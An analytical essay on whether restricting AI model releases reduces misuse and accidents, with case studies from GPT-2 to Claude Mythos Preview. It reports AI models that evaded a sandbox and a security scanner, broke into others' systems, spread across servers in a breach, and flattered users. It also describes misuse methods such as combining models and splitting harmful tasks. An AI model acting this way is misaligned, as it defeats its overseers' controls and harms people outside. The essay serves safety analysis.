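Amateurs might plausibly not know how capable a substitute is, but professional hackers probably had little trouble finding out about GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the model's ExploitBench score, and news reports compared the model with Mythos Preview. Attackers may take longer to notice a model whose developer has not measured its dangerous skills or doesn't advertise them.

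According to the brief, it is also questionable whether switching is easy, because moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can take computing power and technical work, though switching probably takes little effort in most cases. An attacker who has built tools around one model may also have to adapt them to another.

Attackers without powerful computers can rent them or use a company that hosts open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such a company knows which models it runs, so it could work with the developer to monitor or moderate their use. This could make switching to an open-weight model riskier for attackers who depend on these services. It would not stop anyone who runs the model privately, which a criminal group planning a profitable attack can probably afford to do.

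The substitute's own refusals make switching only slightly harder, because attackers can download a copy with the refusals already removed. For hacking, most professional attackers could therefore probably switch within weeks of a good open-weight model's release, while many amateurs would fail or not try.

Williams and colleagues think the last condition, that attackers gain nothing from combining models, is unlikely to hold. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this by asking models for useful programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then a leading closed model, refused to write such code. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B complied but usually wasn't capable enough. Neither model succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts alone, but together they succeeded in 43%. Claude did the difficult but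 harmless work, and Llama did the harmful part, which was easy.

The benefit of combining models varied a lot. The open-weight Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with Claude 3 Opus, but Mixtral 8x7B improved only from 25% to 31%. Jones and colleagues used artificial tasks and had GPT-4 grade the results. The exact figures are a poor guide to today's models, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model's weakness. Success rates generally rose when either model in the pair was stronger.

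A developer has a reason to keep restricting a model even after an equally capable substitute appears, since attackers might do more with both models than with the substitute alone. But the restriction has to limit who can use the model. If the model only refuses harmful requests, attackers can still send it the harmless parts of the job. Tests of one model at a time therefore overestimate how much misuse refusals prevent.

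Better open-weight models can also weaken the safeguards on a closed model that is already on sale. An open-weight model can do this without matching the closed one, as long as it can handle the harmful part of the work, so some of the harm may return before the measured lag ends. For this reason, Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing for such combinations of models as long as a model is in use.

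### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out one of the most detailed studies of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, then compared it with models people could already use. They wanted to know what an attacker could do with the weights, since someone able to retrain the model could get past its refusals.

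OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff and could spend millions of dollars on further training. They played this attacker using the company's best training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly 0% without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

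They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In both areas, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

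The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and clearly better than all three other open-weight models at solving problems with real experiments. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

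Further training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, and every version scored below o3 on hacking puzzles. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of the software might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

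They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area.

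OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models the way it retrained gpt-oss, so they probably looked weaker in the comparison than a determined attacker could have made them. This would exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. But the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because, for biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals. This version represented what attackers might get from the public one through jailbreaks or by splitting up their requests. An attacker who couldn't get past o3's safeguards would have gained more from gpt-oss than this comparison suggests. The comparison with other open-weight models doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the release added little.

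The study measures models' capabilities, which only partly determine harm. It does not estimate how many people would misuse gpt-oss or how many of them would otherwise use DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other differences, such as how easy a model is to run or retrain, could affect its marginal risk. The reassuring result for hacking is also specific to 2025. By summer 2026, GLM-5.3 was completing some of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

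### Many small increases

Wallace and colleagues warn that small marginal risks can add up to a large one. If developers compare each release only with the models already available, a series of small steps could produce a very dangerous open-weight model without any single release looking like a major change.

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises risk by no more than 5% over the models already available. Fifteen successive releases could each raise risk by the full 5% and pass, but together they would more than double it. If the rule instead compared each release with the level of risk before the first one, the second release would fail, because the total increase would be 10.25%.

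Williams and colleagues worry that such a rise could go unnoticed because each decision looks reasonable on its own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes approving open-weight models by comparing them with earlier ones as a "slippery slope" and warns that the total risk could grow exponentially.

The usual defence of marginal risk is that absolute risk is much harder to measure. Williams and colleagues accept this because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little evidence, while researchers can give two models the same test. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *MARIA* for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, since the true outcomes may be delayed, expensive to find out or unknowable.

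Although absolute risk is difficult to measure, developers can measure marginal risk against a fixed point in the past instead of continually updating the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both approaches: developers can use a standard set at a particular time or consider only what their own model adds.

Some researchers have begun to estimate how much harm AI adds to a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate the harm expected without language models, then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cases such as ransomware attacks on small companies. The results depend on many uncertain guesses, but newer models don't automatically become part of the baseline.

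A developer could report both figures. The increase over current models indicates how much harm its own restriction can still prevent, and the increase since 2023 indicates how dangerous the available models have collectively become. If the first is low and the second is high, the developer's restriction may achieve little by itself, but the total risk may still justify rules for every developer.

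A low marginal risk also does not settle who is responsible for the harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Similarly, if three models would each enable the same attack, each developer can say that withdrawing its model would not prevent the attack.

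The developer that publishes the first good open-weight substitute cannot defend its release by saying that a substitute already exists. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, there was no comparable open-weight model for writing exploits, though later developers could cite GLM-5.3 as one.

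## Which risks does staging reduce whatever rivals release?

Staging is most useful against harm caused by a product's own faults, such as dangerous medical advice or unauthorised actions. People don't seek out this kind of harm, so they won't turn to a rival's product to find it, and a smaller release exposes fewer people to the faults.

### Why accident risks add up

Williams and colleagues argue that accident risk probably grows with the number of people who use risky models. If one company's chatbot gives bad health advice and a second company relaxes its safeguards to match, the second company's customers are put at risk too, while the first company's are no safer.

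The same reasoning applies to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Williams and colleagues imagine two models that each carry a 1% chance of such an event, and say that together they could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Ten such models would bring it to about 9.6%. If two models shared a fault and always failed together, the chance would stay at 1%, but there would then be two systems out of control at once. (The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure for any model.)

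Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, which would make the total risk greater than the sum of the individual risks. Something similar has happened within one company. In the Hugging Face breach, agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and divided up the work, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

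A rare fault causes harm more often when more people use a model. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would occur about once a week among 1,000 testers who each have ten conversations a week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If each had one conversation a week, the same fault would occur 50,000 times a week.

Small stages are also bad at finding rare faults, for the same reason. If testers have only 1,000 conversations in total, this fault has less than a 10% chance of appearing. A developer therefore has to keep watching as it widens access, because each larger group can reveal faults that the previous one was too small to show.

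The risk depends on what a model is permitted to do as well as on how many people use it. A model that can only write text may give someone a wrong answer, but one that can run commands may also delete their files. A developer can limit this kind of harm by giving everyone the model but letting only a few users run it with access to the internet or other software.

The benefit of a delay can still disappear if customers switch to a rival's model. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer delays a model that would have had a million users and caused one serious accident per 100,000 of them, or ten in all. If 30% of those people use a rival's model that causes accidents twice as often, they suffer six accidents, so the delay prevents only four. If more than half switch, the delay causes more accidents than it prevents. The benefit therefore depends on the rival's accident rate as well as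 its model's capability. Many customers would probably keep using the developer's previous model, in which case most of the benefit would remain.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found serious faults in a model by monitoring its limited internal use. The model was built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it. OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't caught this.

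In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox before publishing the results.

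In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a login credential and wrote that it was doing so to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could be unacceptable as a whole.

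OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that its models got worse at this as a task went on.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

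Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. That judgement is debatable, because in one missed case the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI acknowledges that the replay was an imperfect test, since the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. Still, several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

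If OpenAI had gone straight to a public release, customers might have discovered these faults on their own computers, whatever rivals had released.

But even an internal stage can have irreversible effects. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public contest entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest. A faster way to train a small model is harmless enough, but a working exploit would have been a much more serious leak.

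### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a small stage can fail. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread user complaints, including that the model had supported delusions.

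OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and users' positive reaction, and it released the update.

OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because people often enjoy flattery, so a model could score higher with them by flattering them. Training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A limited release helps only if the developer measures the right thing and will act on a bad result.

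OpenAI's control over the hosted product limited the damage. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But the small trial had missed the problem, and by the time it became clear, the update had reached ChatGPT's users generally.

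The company promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user ratings look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general launch.

OpenAI has since blocked a release over faults of this kind. In *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the model fell short on safety and alignment, including honesty. It isn't clear how much the GPT-4o episode influenced that decision.

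### Accidents before any release

Restricting customers' access does not reduce the risk of accidents inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI was testing internally and never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

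This internal stage had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found in tests that the standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI believes the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

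One OpenAI team had also noticed a warning sign in late May, when it saw an agent using the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the agents' unauthorised communication was, and testing resumed.

A developer can learn the right lesson at one stage and still fail to apply it elsewhere in the company. OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked the company's own agents to the Hugging Face breach. It had learned to monitor whole sessions when staff used one internal model, but it had not extended adequate monitoring to the evaluations of another.

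Whenever OpenAI trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the training or testing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

Even so, the company's public statements put more emphasis on the final check before release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that development should be safe inside the company too, but that the bar is "extremely high" for models it ships to users. That emphasis makes sense for faults like flattery, which do more harm as more people use the product, but less sense for loss of control, because a single capable model with a way to reach the internet can do serious damage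 before it has any customers.

### What controlled access teaches about misuse

Controlled access also helps a developer understand misuse. When a model runs on the developer's own service, attempts to misuse it leave records, and the developer can close accounts and revise its safeguards. OpenAI (2024) made this argument when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for views on open-weight models. OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own computers without dealing with OpenAI.

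OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to favour this arrangement. The argument about visibility is still sound, but closing the accounts did not necessarily prevent any attacks, since the hackers may have continued with other tools. OpenAI accepted that the abilities of leading models would eventually spread widely.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a more detailed example, an operation that used Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

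The attackers had claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. They also broke the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, much as the long-horizon model's individual actions had at OpenAI. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers (automated filters) that detect hacking and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

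This came too late for a handful of victims, whose systems the attackers had already entered. But without records from its own service, Anthropic might never have known its model was involved, and would have had no accounts to close.

A developer can also learn from many cases together. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Once AI was doing the technical work, the number of different techniques attackers used was a poor guide to how dangerous they were, though security teams often rely on it. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

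A better sign was whether attackers had built software around the model that let it carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. Anthropic updated its classifiers to look for the highest-risk attackers. It also shared some of the results with Verizon, which publishes an annual report on data breaches.

In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The rise may not reflect attackers in general, because the sample contains only people Anthropic caught and had detailed information about.

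This evidence supports keeping a model on the developer's own service more than it supports limiting the number of users, because the espionage group used a product on general sale.

### Late, partial and private lessons

Such lessons can also take a long time to learn. Anthropic's study of banned accounts appeared in June 2026, about 15 months after the start of the period it covers. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in less time than that, so a substitute may be available well before such a study is finished. Individual bans and filter updates are much faster. The espionage investigation, for example, took ten days.

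Stopping one group doesn't stop its methods from spreading either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the way of working it described in November 2025. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of this way of working. Closing accounts also has limits, because attackers can steal other people's access. In one case, an attacker spent about three weeks carrying out more attacks with an AI access key stolen from a victim.

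Some lessons from staged deployment help other companies more than others. GPT-4o's excessive flattery came partly from OpenAI's choice of rewards, so a rival couldn't fix its own model by copying the repair, though it could adopt tests for flattery. Knowing how attackers disguise their requests helps any company that hosts a model, but it doesn't help against someone who runs an open-weight model privately.

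A developer's own records could also be misleading, because if the most capable attackers move to open-weight models, the developer will see less misuse even while the total is rising. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. Its safeguards and access limits may well have helped, but it would have found the same if attackers had switched to other models or avoided detection.

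Other developers can learn from an incident only if they hear about it, and the Hugging Face breach shows how much difference disclosure can make. After OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (Fortune, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison noted that the earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had taken about three months to find it. The company counted six such runs in total (quoted in Willison, 2026), or about one in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody had noticed them.

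Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. A rival's model can therefore add its own accident risk, but its developer can reduce that risk by learning from another company's mistake. How much it can learn depends on what that company chooses to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything five weeks after it first admitted its part in the breach.

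## What did the staged releases of 2019 to 2023 achieve?

OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 and put its image generator DALL-E 2 behind a waiting list in 2022. Meta limited its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023. In each case the public could download the model or something comparable within about six months, but the harm that followed differed greatly.

### GPT-2

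Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue the text fairly coherently for a page or more. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam or abuse.

OpenAI did not promise in February to release the rest. According to MIT Technology Review, it only adopted the plan it called "staged release" in May. It eventually published four versions, which differed in their number of parameters:

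- 124 million on 14 February 2019
- 355 million in May
- 774 million in August
- 1.5 billion on 5 November, the day of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019)

OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for a public discussion. In May, it released the second version partly because it believed many others could train a similar one. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

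One group released the weights of its copy in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience in language modelling, trained a model the same size as the largest GPT-2. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and, like OpenAI, collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided the computers. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

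OpenAI withheld its own largest model for over two more months. In November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the community would have an example of a complete staged release. By then the delay could prevent little misuse and was mainly valuable as a precedent for other developers.

### What OpenAI learned during the delay

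OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that the company watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing the model, but the researchers saw nobody writing code to do it, and the discussions had declined by mid-May.

They thought press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the discussions, so the company's public warning may have attracted some of the people it was worried about. The EFF, a digital rights group, had criticised OpenAI in February for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

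The monitoring could easily miss state agencies and organised criminals, who rarely make their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The finding is better evidence about amateurs, who seemed to lack both the skill and the resources to do much with the model.

OpenAI also gave four universities and research institutes early access to the larger versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. Misuse was therefore possible, though OpenAI had not seen any.

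Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories. The average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million version, but only to 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Staging should work roughly this way, with results from one model informing the decision about the next.

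But OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because outside testers might otherwise worry about losing their place over unflattering results.

Much of the remaining work went into detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. If one in 100 posts on a website came from GPT-2, and the detector was wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of text, then among 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 written by the model and wrongly flag 495 written by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

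Gokaslan and colleagues argued that publishing their model would help defenders, because large language models were the best at recognising text that such models had written. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. OpenAI detected generated text better with RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, than with a GPT-2 of about the same size.

Detectors had to be trained on samples of GPT-2's writing, and samples from the larger versions were the most useful. OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May, so anyone working on detection could start about three months before the students' copy appeared and six months before OpenAI released its largest model. This was a real head start, but the resulting detectors were not good enough.

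### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. According to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022), the company first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people in April 2022 to learn about the model's abilities and limitations before opening it to others. OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list in May and invited a million more from July. When it dropped the waiting list in September, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day.

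OpenAI also restricted what users could make. It had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and its filters blocked sexual and violent requests. By July, the service also rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

The first results were encouraging. Jang (2022) reports in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over three million images by 18 May. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million, that would be at most about 450 confirmed violations. But OpenAI had selected most of these users because it trusted them.

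The waiting list was still in place when Stability AI released a substitute, the image generator Stable Diffusion, on 22 August. Willison (2022) pointed out in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download and run it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists the memory required as 6.9 gigabytes, which many gaming computers had. The company included a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust it or, as Mind Matters (2022) noted, switch it off.

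Misuse had begun even earlier, because the weights had leaked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* reports that users of the forum 4chan made pornographic images of celebrities with the leaked model, and dates the incident to 17 August.

The later harm was much larger. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 versions of image generators online, each retrained to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers examined more than 2,000 of them closely and found that 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. Many of the versions seemed intended for making sexual images.

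Those downloads don't measure the number of victims or images, because some people may never have used what they downloaded and others may have made thousands of pictures. Many versions probably circulate privately. Some of the downloaded versions were based on Flux, a later open-weight model, so Stable Diffusion doesn't account for the whole total.

People have also used Stable Diffusion to make lifelike images of child sexual abuse, including of babies and toddlers, and have sold them online, according to Common Sense Media (2024), which rates media for families. Stability AI removed nude images from the training data for version 2. The Decoder reports that Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended the removal by asking why anyone would publish a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children. He also told critics that they could retrain the model on nude images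 themselves. He meant to reassure artists, but a determined abuser could retrain the model in the same way.

OpenAI's restrictions probably prevented most of this abuse on its own service, but they did little to protect victims once Stable Diffusion was available. OpenAI had spent the four months mainly on improving DALL-E 2's filters, which had no effect on a different model running on a home computer.

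Keeping a model on the developer's servers does not prevent this abuse unless the developer also blocks it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from January 2026 that Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated thousands of images of undressed people an hour on X. At least for this kind of harm, OpenAI's filters were therefore more important than its waiting list, because a filter can still block an abuser's request after the wait for access is over.

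### LLaMA

Meta's approach was riskier because it gave the model's weights to people outside the company. It announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and considered applications individually. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes the intended users as approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Meta said it wanted to widen access to AI and encourage research into its problems, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

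On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications, somebody posted a BitTorrent link on 4chan that let anyone download LLaMA. BitTorrent users copy files from one another's computers, so Meta could not stop the sharing by shutting down a single server. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the download contained the entire package, and that the LLaMA family included models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters.

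The weakness was predictable. In February 2023 Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's work on the GPT-2 report and since moved to Hugging Face, warned that restricting who may download a model is "unreliable as a technical mechanism". A developer can't fully monitor whether approved users share the files. She still thought the restriction useful because it makes sharing a model harder.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have the weights. If each recipient had, hypothetically, an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with four recipients (1 − 0.99⁴) and over 99% with 500. OpenAI had recognised this problem in 2019 and limited its GPT-2 partnerships to four organisations. Its partners either signed a legal agreement or generated text through an interface without holding the weights.

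Meta's restriction gave people almost no time to study the model or prepare for its misuse. A week is too short to train a detector, let alone persuade websites to use one. The restriction may even have left defenders worse off than an open release would have, because law-abiding researchers still had to wait for Meta's approval while others used the leaked copy.

The amount of harm the leak caused is much harder to establish. Vice reported that 4chan users claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines, but this is evidence of use, not of harm. Meta had no records of what people did with leaked copies, and a scam victim usually can't tell which model wrote the message. LLaMA could therefore have contributed to many small harms without anyone tracing them back to it.

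### What went wrong in each case

The delays were all short, but a longer one would not have been equally useful in each case.

| Model | First restricted | Model or substitute available to download | Delay | Why the restriction lost force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months | Students replicated it |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | August 2022 | 4 months | A rival published a substitute |
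| LLaMA | February 2023 | March 2023 | 1 week | Its own weights leaked |

Holding GPT-2 back for another six months would probably have prevented little harm, because few people seemed able or willing to misuse it. OpenAI had worried about text too early. It was right to worry about images, but it controlled only one of the models that could make them. If Stability AI had waited another six months to release its model, some women would probably have been targeted with generated images later or not at all, but OpenAI could not have achieved that by keeping its own waiting list longer.

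Meta's restriction failed because the weights leaked, not because of anything rivals did. Meta could have prevented the leak by controlling the weights better, for instance by having researchers use the model on its servers. But researchers would then have had less freedom to examine or retrain the model, and that freedom was part of the reason Meta gave them the weights. Even without the leak, other developers in 2023 might soon have published something similar.

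The work OpenAI chose to do during its release delays in 2019 and 2022 affected who could benefit from them. Its samples of GPT-2's writing in 2019 helped anyone who wanted to build a detector, whichever model's text they wanted to detect. Its filters for DALL-E 2 in 2022 mainly protected its own service.

### Why these cases are a poor guide to stronger models

GPT-2 caused little visible harm mainly because it was a weak model, so restricting it could not have prevented much harm even if the restriction had worked perfectly. The case therefore can't show whether restricting a dangerous model would be worthwhile. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable, so GPT-2's limited harm doesn't discredit later warnings, although some treat it as a false alarm.

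It does show how hard it is to predict harm. Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement, said that justifying present policy with imagined future risks is a "big problem" when nobody can foresee how severe those risks will be (quoted in Willison, 2024). But a developer that can't predict harm may release a harmful model too early as well as restrict a harmless one.

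Fewer groups can copy a leading model now than in 2019. Two students could copy GPT-2 that year for $50,000 of computing, and by May 2024 anyone could train its smallest version in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Students can't copy a leading model of 2026, but well-funded companies can catch up with it. Recent lags of four to eight months are close to the six months it took to copy GPT-2. The success of a restriction now depends on a few companies instead of anyone with a modest research grant, which makes an agreement to delay more feasible, though one company can still break it.

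The LLaMA leak has limited relevance to a closed model, because approved customers can't leak weights they never receive.

The three cases are also a poor test of whether a head start helps defenders. Nobody can alter a photograph to stop an image generator from undressing the person in it, and the GPT-2 detectors were too inaccurate to stop spam on their own. People can patch software flaws, however, so the same four months could prevent much more harm from hacking than from fake images.

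OpenAI could reasonably publish a small version of GPT-2 and watch for misuse over several months because early misuse was likely to be mild. People used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of celebrities before its official release. Watching for misuse between stages is a much worse way to decide whether to continue if the first sign that a stronger model is dangerous is a successful attack on a hospital.

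## What did holding back Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build serious exploits, to selected defenders. They had it for nearly five months before anyone could download a comparable model, and they used it to find thousands of flaws. But public records confirm only several hundred repairs from that period, and nobody has measured how many attacks the delay prevented.

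### From April to August

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software many others depend on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that the company expected similar models to spread and wanted defenders to find software flaws before attackers had such models. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* (2026) put the number of organisations with access at about 40, while Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), put it at about 50. By then Anthropic had already spent a few months scanning open-source projects with the model, so it had a longer head start than its partners.

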